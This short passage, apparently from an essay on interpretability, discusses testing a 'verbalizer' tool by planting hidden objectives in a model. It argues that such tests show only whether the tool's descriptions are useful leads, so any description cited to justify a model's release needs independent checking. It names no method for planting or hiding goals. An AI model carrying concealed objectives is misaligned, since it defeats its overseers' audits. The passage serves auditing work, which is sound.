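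The objection is strongest when people use a tool for something its proxy task didn't test. Planted objectives, for example, test whether a verbalizer's descriptions are useful leads, not whether any single one is true. A lab can use such a tool to decide where to look without understanding the model in Olah's sense. But if the lab wants to cite one of the tool's descriptions as a reason to release the model, someone has to check that description by other means.
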